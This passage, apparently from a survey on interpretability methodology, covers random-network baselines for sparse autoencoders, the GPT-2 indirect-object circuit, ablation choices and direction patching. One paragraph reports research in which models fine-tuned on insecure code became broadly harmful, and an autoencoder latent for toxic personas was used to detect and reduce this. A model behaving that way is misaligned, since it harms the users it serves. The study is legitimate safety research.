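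Most of the extra work takes little compute. Shuffling labels requires no new run of the language model, and estimating uncertainty by resampling reuses the stored hidden states. Rotations and randomising a single block take at most one extra run. Using twenty fully random networks takes 20 extra runs but doesn't require training the language model. A researcher on a small budget can check whether a result holds across training seeds only if someone has published models trained from several seeds.

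Some people expect better interpretability methods to solve these problems without more statistics, but Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. They accept that a network may implement one true algorithm, as others believe, but finding it still requires evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. Choosing the simplest explanation helps only when one is simpler than the rest.

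Another view is that explanations are descriptive statistics of the model. This works for a probe's accuracy, but a claim that a component carries out a particular step needs evidence from interventions. More practical researchers judge an explanation by its usefulness. Méloux and colleagues largely agree, but note that a test of usefulness without a baseline can also produce false positives.

They exempt studies of how well people understand explanations, and exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. The exemption for exploration is reasonable, because someone trying out layers and prompts has no claim to defend yet. But the reviews that suggested a hypothesis cannot also be used to test it. To report the best of 240 components as a finding, the experimenter needs new reviews or a correction for all 240 tests.

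## Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, unlike a probe, which can find only properties the experimenter has already labelled. The SAE breaks hidden states into a large set of directions, called latents, and a second language model then describes what each latent responds to. These descriptions can sound just as meaningful when the network has never been trained, so the comparison with random networks matters as much as it did for the sentiment probe on BERT.

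### How a TopK autoencoder works

A hidden state in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 numbers, and the model probably has to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction, and these directions overlap, which causes little interference if only a few concepts are active at a time. An SAE is meant to recover these directions from the hidden states alone.

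The TopK version has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one value for each latent. The TopK function keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its latent's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds the results to rebuild the hidden state. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the reconstruction loss, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. If $k$ is 32, the SAE rebuilds each hidden state from 32 directions, so training favours directions that recur in many texts.

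Other designs limit the active latents differently. The original ReLU version sets negative values to zero and penalizes the sum of the rest. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others.

### Labels from a second model

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for a person to inspect. Researchers therefore collect passages that strongly activate a latent and ask a language model to write a short description of what the passages have in common.

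To score the description, a program marks tokens that activate the latent in some further passages, and tokens that don't in others. A language model reads the description and judges which passages have the right tokens marked. This test is called fuzzing, and its score is an AUROC. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from EleutherAI, objects that such scores mix the quality of the description with the clarity of the latent, so a clear latent can score badly because the labelling model described it poorly.

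Top examples can also mislead. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often seemed to share one simple concept, but the top sentences from a different dataset could suggest another. They found the same effect for directions that combine several neurons. This happened partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of English, so a description can hold up on new passages from the same dataset and still be wrong about the neuron. They recommended testing every description on several datasets.

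### Randomising the language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 latents for every number in the hidden state, or 262,144 for the largest model, with 32 active per token. It learned from 100 million tokens of text, and the researchers scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each one. They compared five versions of each model:

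- the trained model
- a model with all its parameters, including the embeddings, replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as each original matrix
- a model randomised in the same way, but with its trained embeddings and output matrix kept
- Pythia's published starting point, before any training
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it appeared

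In the largest model, the label scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random networks were also generally closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. Repeating part of the work with a billion training tokens gave similar results.

With only 100 latents per autoencoder, a small difference could have gone unnoticed. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, a gap of less than about 0.04 between two averages could easily be due to chance. Because the scores overlap, a high score is weak evidence that the network was trained, even if the averages differ slightly.

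This can happen because the activations of a latent that detects one token are easy to predict, even from a description that makes the latent sound more abstract. In one fully randomised network, a latent responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In an untrained network, another latent responded to "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches or Asics shoes.

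Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. They took the passages used for labelling, added up the latent's activation on each distinct token $t$, and converted the totals into shares $p_t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds only to the token "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose through the layers, as expected if later layers represent ideas that many words can express. In the random networks, entropy tended to stay lower and did not show this rise.

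High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent reflects something the model learned, because the control had high entropy throughout. Its latents responded to many tokens in no pattern that the labelling model could describe. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse label scores. Only the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had latents with both high entropy and high label scores, and these are the best candidates for something the model learned. The measure is still rough, because a learned latent might respond to a single word only when that word has a particular meaning, and would then have low entropy.

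### Why a small model is a poor place to calibrate

The gap in label scores between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models. A researcher who tried the method on Pythia-70M might conclude that label scores detect learned features, then rely on them in Pythia-6.9B, where the gap had largely disappeared. A claim about a trained model therefore needs a comparison with a random network of the same size.

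It isn't clear why the gap shrinks. The smallest model's autoencoder had 32,768 latents, and the largest model's had eight times as many. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger autoencoder had room for a separate latent for every token. But on Pythia-1B, an autoencoder with only twice as many latents as the hidden state has dimensions, and four active at a time, still got similar label scores, though its reconstructions were much worse. So the number of latents probably isn't the whole explanation, and the label score can fail to reveal that an autoencoder is badly limited or that a model is untrained.

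Two earlier studies found clearer differences. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the pattern in small models. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They checked latents against known facts about the board, a stricter test than asking a language model for a plausible description. Heap and colleagues suggest that the data matter too. Sparse structure in text is already meaningful because most words are rare and a rare word usually corresponds to a rare concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

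### What a random network preserves

The latents found in a random network may be real features of its input. Suppose that the input vectors are sparse combinations of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same entries of $z$ are active. An SAE trained on $Wx$ can still find them and would describe the data correctly.

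Heap and colleagues also found signs of another explanation, that random layers may create some of the apparent structure themselves. When they passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the inputs had real sparse structure. They leave open which explanation matters more in Pythia.

### Autoencoders that miss the true features

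Another way to test an SAE is to give it data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 100 numbers, each combining 20 on average of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones, and measured how closely each true direction matched its nearest latent.

When some features were much more common than others, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a version with nested sets of latents) recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the other features because, under the distribution used, the most common 8% account for about 55% of all activations.

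Frequency can't explain the results in the other setting, where every feature was equally common. The same three architectures still explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features. It had found other directions that could reconstruct the data.

TopK, which Heap and colleagues used, was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they were not. Korznikov and colleagues call this advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because TopK did no better than the others against random baselines on a real language model. But TopK also came first on another synthetic benchmark with correlated features, so its advantage doesn't depend on the features being independent.

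### Randomising the autoencoder

For the real model, Korznikov and colleagues left Gemma-2-2B as it was and randomised part of the SAE. Their test asks whether the autoencoder's training matters, while Heap and colleagues asked whether the language model's training does. They built three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout, and training adjusts only when each latent is active.
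- A frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared the SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability score measures how often a language model, given a latent's description, correctly predicts whether the latent is active on a passage. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best matches a concept, such as a profession, and measures how well it classifies new examples. Causal editing copies some latents from one subject to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still name French as the language Parisians speak.

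In the paper's main comparison, the baselines and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The frozen decoder, whose random directions were drawn to match the covariance of the hidden states, scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.55 on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing and 0.66 on sparse probing.

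The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a learned feature at right angles to that point, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of lining up closely with a given feature, which is true, but a partial match may be enough for these tests. Their results for tighter limits help to show how much that freedom matters:

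| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest cosine with a feature at right angles | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Sparse probing scores hardly depend on whether training can change the decoder's directions. With 73,728 latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance. Causal editing scores fall clearly when the directions are completely fixed, so learned directions seem to matter for editing.

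The causal-editing score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.49, while the fully trained one scored 0.53. The trained SAEs had almost no success for a baseline to match at that layer, or at a later layer of Gemma where they scored 0.51.

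Across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with three seeds each. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group match them. A more defensible conclusion is that a good score alone doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations rather than SAEs themselves.

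Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard tests five times on one SAE for the same layer of Gemma, changing only the random seed of the test. Scores from two single runs of the sparse-probing test had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise. For the interpretability test the threshold was about 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, although the two studies ran that test differently.

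Two other common tests did worse in Chanin's audit. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE trained, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

A small group can run baselines like these. Each SAE in the Gemma and Llama experiments took about 12 hours on one data-centre graphics card, so adding all three baselines takes about a day and a half.

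### Features of the activations or of the model

Even an SAE that beat every baseline could describe the hidden states accurately but misidentify the features the model uses. An SAE is trained only on the hidden states, without information about what later layers do with them, so it may find patterns that the model's later computation doesn't depend on.

Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE could use one latent for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time, or one latent for each of the four combinations, with only one active. Training for sparsity favours the combinations, so the SAE would have a "red square" latent although nothing in the model uses red squares as a unit.

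Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. If three features of one kind and three of another are active together, describing them separately takes six latents, while describing every pair takes nine. The SAE would then tend to keep them separate. But the model might still use the pairs, because the sparsest description of the hidden states isn't necessarily the one later layers use.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a "red square" latent is still useful. An experimenter can add the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of "red", and knowing which concepts are present is valuable even if the model divides them differently. Critics answer that the same argument would justify using the raw coordinates of the hidden state, which lose no information. This objection seems too strong, since few people can read a concept from raw coordinates, but it shows that an easily readable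 description doesn't necessarily match how the model divides concepts.

A more practical reply is to change a latent and check whether the output changes as expected. If it does, the model uses something along that direction. This can rule out a latent that reflects only unused patterns in the data. It can't easily distinguish the model's own feature from a nearby, overlapping direction, because changing either one will affect the output in similar ways.

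Some newer methods use more of the model's computation. A transcoder, for example, learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single hidden state. But if a layer only rotates its input, any pattern in the data that the model doesn't use still passes through intact, and a transcoder can find it in both the input and the output.

### Whether two training runs agree

If SAEs recovered a fixed set of true features, two SAEs trained on the same hidden states should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by changing only the random seed. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents in one run had a counterpart in the other. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, even though TopK was best at recovering known features in the synthetic tests.

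The unmatched latents may still be meaningful. If the model has millions of features, two SAEs could each find a different subset of them. But an experimenter with one SAE can't treat its latents as a complete list of the model's concepts, or take a missing latent as evidence that the model lacks a concept. Agreement between two SAEs wouldn't show that their latents reflect something the model learned either, since two SAEs trained on a random network might both find the same single-token latents.

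More training data may not help much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) increased the training data from 5 million to 50 million tokens. In the sparsest SAE for which it gives scores, the label score stayed at 0.70, and the share of the model's performance preserved by the reconstructions rose only from 0.92 to 0.93. The paper also argues that good functional scores don't guarantee reproducible features.

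### Where autoencoders have helped

The strongest results for SAEs come from using them to find a candidate direction and then intervening on it to test it. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that became harmful in many areas after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. They used an SAE to look for latents whose activity had changed and found one associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. This evidence doesn't depend on the label score or on whether another SAE would divide the space the same way.

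SAEs have a mixed record on other practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results and gave SAEs a lower priority. The AxBench study found the same year that simple methods steered models better than SAEs did. According to a response to AxBench, mentioned on a Stanford page titled *Methodological disaster zone*, SAEs can beat those methods. That dispute is about how well SAEs control a model's output, so settling it would not fix the problem with label scores.

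## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

The most closely studied intervention results in any language model concern how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers have since retested this circuit with different ablations, prompts and measures, and parts of the original account have held up much better than others.

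### The task and its score

In the example, Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Every name, place and object is a single token. The indirect object's name can come first (ABBA, as in the example) or second (BABA).

The usual measure for this task is the logit difference, which is GPT-2's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) for Mary minus its logit for John. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and was positive for 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$.

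The logit difference ignores every token except the two names. The correct name had an average probability of 49%, so the model often gave substantial probability to words that were neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts, probably because an answer there counted as correct only if it was the most likely of all tokens. A circuit that accounts for the logit difference explains how GPT-2 chooses between the two names, but not why it writes a name at all.

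### One patch, step by step

Suppose the experimenter uses these two prompts for activation patching:

- Target: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Source: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right answer to both is Mary, and only the order of the first two names differs. The experimenter runs the source prompt and stores the outputs of four heads at the last token. The heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. The experimenter then runs the target prompt, overwrites the same four outputs with the stored ones, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. The logits might look like this (the numbers are invented):

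| Run | Mary | John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, unchanged | 14.9 | 11.4 | 3.5 |
| Target, unchanged | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Target, with four head outputs from the source | 12.8 | 13.8 | −1.0 |

The invented differences are close to the real averages, which Wang and colleagues found fell from 3.55 to −0.99. These heads carry information about where the repeated name first appeared, not simply the answer, because the patched model prefers John even though neither prompt calls for that answer. The repeated name first appeared in the first position in the source, so later heads avoid the name in that position in the target, Mary, and copy John.

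The four heads also carry some information about which name to avoid. To separate the two signals, the researchers patched from prompts that changed one, the other or both:

| Signal about the repeated name's identity | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The six averages roughly fit a sum of two effects,

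$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error is 7% of the unpatched difference. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity.

### Working back from the answer

Patching a head's output affects everything downstream of it, so the result does not show which later component was responsible. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a single route. They replaced one head's output with its value from a prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". They kept every other head's output at its original value, so the change could reach its destination only through the residual stream and the MLPs.

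They started with direct routes to the output. Three heads raised the logit difference most, and on average these heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether the heads copy names, the researchers passed the vectors of various names through each head's value and output matrices. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence these three, and continued backwards until they had seven classes:

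| Class | Heads | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy John's name to the token after its first appearance |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second John to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Locate the first John through the token after it |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to Mary and copy the name to the output |
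| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute to the output when the name movers are ablated |

These assignments are weaker for heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have blurred attention patterns and which Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy". The account also leaves out the MLPs. Ablating any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

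### Where the 87% comes from

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by mean-ablating every head outside it. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps whatever is constant across those prompts, such as where names appear, and removes information about which name is repeated. Setting the output to zero would be simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value that the model may never produce, and later layers may depend on the head's usual average.

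With everything outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This percentage is the circuit's reported faithfulness.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit's 0.46. The smaller circuit was therefore more faithful, but Wang and colleagues preferred the larger one because they also judged circuits by completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should have the same effect on both. The larger circuit passed this test when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that made the circuit and model differ most, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the whole logit difference, so the full model can evidently use parts that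 are not in the circuit.

The 87% also depends heavily on how the experimenter ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies that had located behaviour in transformers and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the same 26-head circuit in several ways:

- Wang and colleagues defined the circuit as a set of connections between heads but ablated whole heads. Ablating individual connections gave substantially higher scores. When this was done at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, although this version tests the original hypothesis most directly.
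- Taking the replacement values from a single three-name prompt, instead of an average, lowered the scores.
- Ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered them too.
- Averaging over more three-name prompts raised them.

A score over 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) found this for Wang and colleagues' circuit when it replaced the other heads' outputs with values from corrupted prompts. One likely reason is that such ablations remove heads that normally reduce the model's preference for the right name.

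Different ablations test different tasks, so better measurement would not produce a single correct score. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it when the ablation swaps in values from another input, which leaves positions intact. Three automated search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" by the kind of ablation the methods used.

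Zero ablation of GPT-2 tests for both the mechanism that makes the model output a name and the mechanism that picks which one. Mean ablation preserves the model's tendency to output a name, so it tests only for the second mechanism.

### Averages that hide the prompts

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 6.5 on one and 0.5 on the other. The circuit's average is also 3.5, so its faithfulness is 100%, although it doesn't match the model's logit difference on either prompt.

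Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's scores on individual prompts varied widely, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points and some scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The extreme scores come from dividing by the model's logit difference when it is small. If the model's difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging the logit differences before dividing. Scoring each prompt separately and then averaging gave substantially higher results.

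Scores were also consistently higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts, so the mix of templates affects the main reported score. Reporting the median and range of the per-prompt errors would avoid most of these problems without extra computation.

### Self-repair

Path patching had shown that the three name movers have the largest direct effect on the answer, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. An experimenter who relied on ablation alone would wrongly conclude that these heads hardly matter.

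The two results are compatible because later heads change their outputs when the name movers are ablated. In an invented example, the name movers add 3.0 to the logit difference, the negative name movers subtract 2.0, and everything else adds 2.5, for a total of 3.5. If, after the name movers are ablated, the negative name movers subtract only 0.2 and everything else adds 3.5, the total falls only to 3.3. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect.

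Part of this self-repair has a simple explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) follows work by Callum McDougall and colleagues in treating head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. Without the name movers there is less to suppress, so the head subtracts less. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it even began to help slightly. Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but did not test this.

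At most six of the eight backup heads can respond to the loss of the name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* excludes the other two, heads 9.0 and 9.7, from its test because they are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and so receive no input from them. The third name mover is a layer later, so ablating all three can't change what 9.0 and 9.7 compute, though it can change how much their output counts after the model's final rescaling step.

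### Two pathways and identifiability

In self-repair, some heads change when others fail, but redundancy causes similar trouble even if nothing changes. Suppose a system has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, and two components, $A$ and $B$, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Wang and colleagues raised the problem of two such parallel circuits in 2022, and Méloux and colleagues use a system with two sufficient pathways to define when an explanation is unique.

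They treat an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that has to answer questions $q$ about the full system $\mathfrak{C}$. Its average error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q))\bigr]$$

Here $\mu$ specifies which questions the experimenter asks and how often, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures how far that answer is from the true one. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest possible error, apart from differences the experimenter has chosen to ignore. When several candidates tie, running more prompts with the same questions doesn't distinguish them.

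For the two-pathway system with $X=1$, the outputs are:

| Question | Full system | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with the circuit intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after ablating A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after ablating B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A standard faithfulness test covers only the first question, and all three circuits pass. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components, which is the only complete description, and leaves a tie between the other two. Since $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, no general preference for simplicity can break the tie. Answering the second and third questions as well identifies the circuit with both components. An experimenter who ablated only one component at a time would see no effect from either and might dismiss both.

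Wang and colleagues' completeness test addresses questions like those in the last two rows, which is why it exposed a gap that the 87% figure did not. No one knows how many other sets of heads would do equally well, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads and so about $2\times10^{43}$ possible sets, far too many to check. In toy networks small enough for an exhaustive search, a 2025 study by Maxime Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits, and many remained after selecting for both faithfulness and small size. Some of these searches also found circuits in random networks.

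### Automated searches and formal tests

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but newer programs search for circuits automatically. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection, without patching them one by one. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradients over several points between two inputs. In a 2025 study, Maxime Méloux and colleagues repeated EAP-IG with resampled data, reworded prompts and different settings. The resulting circuits varied considerably, so a single run finds only one of the circuits the method could produce.

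The choice of test prompts can matter even more than the choice of prompts used to find a circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find GPT-2 circuits containing 5% of the connections and measured their faithfulness, for which a perfect match would normally score 1. On BABA prompts, the circuit found from ABBA prompts scored 0.20 and the one found from BABA prompts scored 0.12. On ABBA prompts, they scored −0.12 and −0.25. A circuit found from ordinary two-person prompts scored 0.07 on prompts of the same kind, −0.41 when they contained filler and −0.62 when they mentioned three people. These circuits were poor even on the kinds of prompts used to find them, so their failure on other prompts is stronger evidence against EAP at this circuit size than against the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

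In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed formal hypothesis tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met these criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Méloux and colleagues regard these tests as the closest existing practice to the testing they recommend, although passing them does not show that a circuit is unique.

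### Patching a single direction

Researchers also patch single directions instead of whole components. For a direction $v$ of length one, the patched state is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

which gives $h_B$ the same position along $v$ as $h_A$ and leaves everything else alone. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer in the intended way even when the model does not normally use that direction.

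Two dimensions are enough to see how. Let the horizontal axis be a direction that differs between the prompts but that no later layer reads. Let the vertical axis be a direction that later layers would respond to, but that is zero for both prompts. The states are $h_A=(1,0)$ and $h_B=(-1,0)$. Patching along either axis does nothing, since nothing reads the first and the prompts don't differ on the second. But if $v$ is the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the patched state is

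$$h_B' = (-1,0)+(1,1) = (0,1)$$

The vertical coordinate is now 1, a value that neither prompt produced. The difference along the unread axis has activated a dormant axis, which changes the output.

MLPs provide plenty of unread directions. The hidden layer of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 numbers, and the model compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues swapped the order of the two names, as in the patch above, and used a method called distributed alignment search to find the direction that best reversed GPT-2's answer. They tried this in the MLP of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer:

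| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that could not influence the output on its own eliminated most of the direction's effect, while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Patching the MLP's entire hidden layer had no useful effect. As with the probes and sparse autoencoders, the method produced a convincing result even on an untrained component. When Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights, the search found a direction with an even larger effect than the one in the trained MLP.

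### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They attribute Makelov et al.'s findings to distributed representations, in which information is spread across many numbers, some of it along directions that later layers don't use. They argue that a good direction will often have an unused part, so losing some of the effect when that part is removed doesn't show that anything is wrong.

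They illustrate this with a toy network that has three hidden units with values $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit clearly carries the signal. When they patch that unit's value from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, the output becomes 5. When they patch using only the part of that unit's direction that affects the output, they get 1.8, so the test rejects the third unit.

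The result in this example depends on whether the remaining part of the direction, which is shorter than length one, is rescaled to the length of one that the patch formula assumes. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but a patch that uses the first two units, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, also passes. Without rescaling, that patch keeps 40% of its effect, while a patch that uses the third unit keeps only 20%. The test can't separate the two directions in this network under either convention, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about using it alone.

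They object to the GPT-2 evidence because the MLP patch reversed only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. A percentage fall in the logit difference can also make a small effect look large. If a patch lowers one name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that one component should not be expected to reverse the answer alone, since four heads write the position signal and three read it.

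In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair will overfit and probably won't work for any other.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop the search method, is an author of both papers. Makelov and colleagues accept that patching directions can work, and they present the residual-stream direction as a success. They say the illusion seems strongest with small datasets, and they have shown it in only two settings. Wu and colleagues accept that the situation Makelov and colleagues describe in MLPs will be common. When they replicated the experiment, they found nearly the same contrast, with 70% of answers reversed in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

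The remaining dispute is partly about what a patch is meant to show. The MLP result is genuine, though weak, if the claim is only that setting a direction to a certain value changes the answer. But a claim about a circuit is a claim that GPT-2 uses the direction when nobody intervenes, so the experimenter also needs to show that the direction's active part varies on normal prompts.

### Which causal claims hold up

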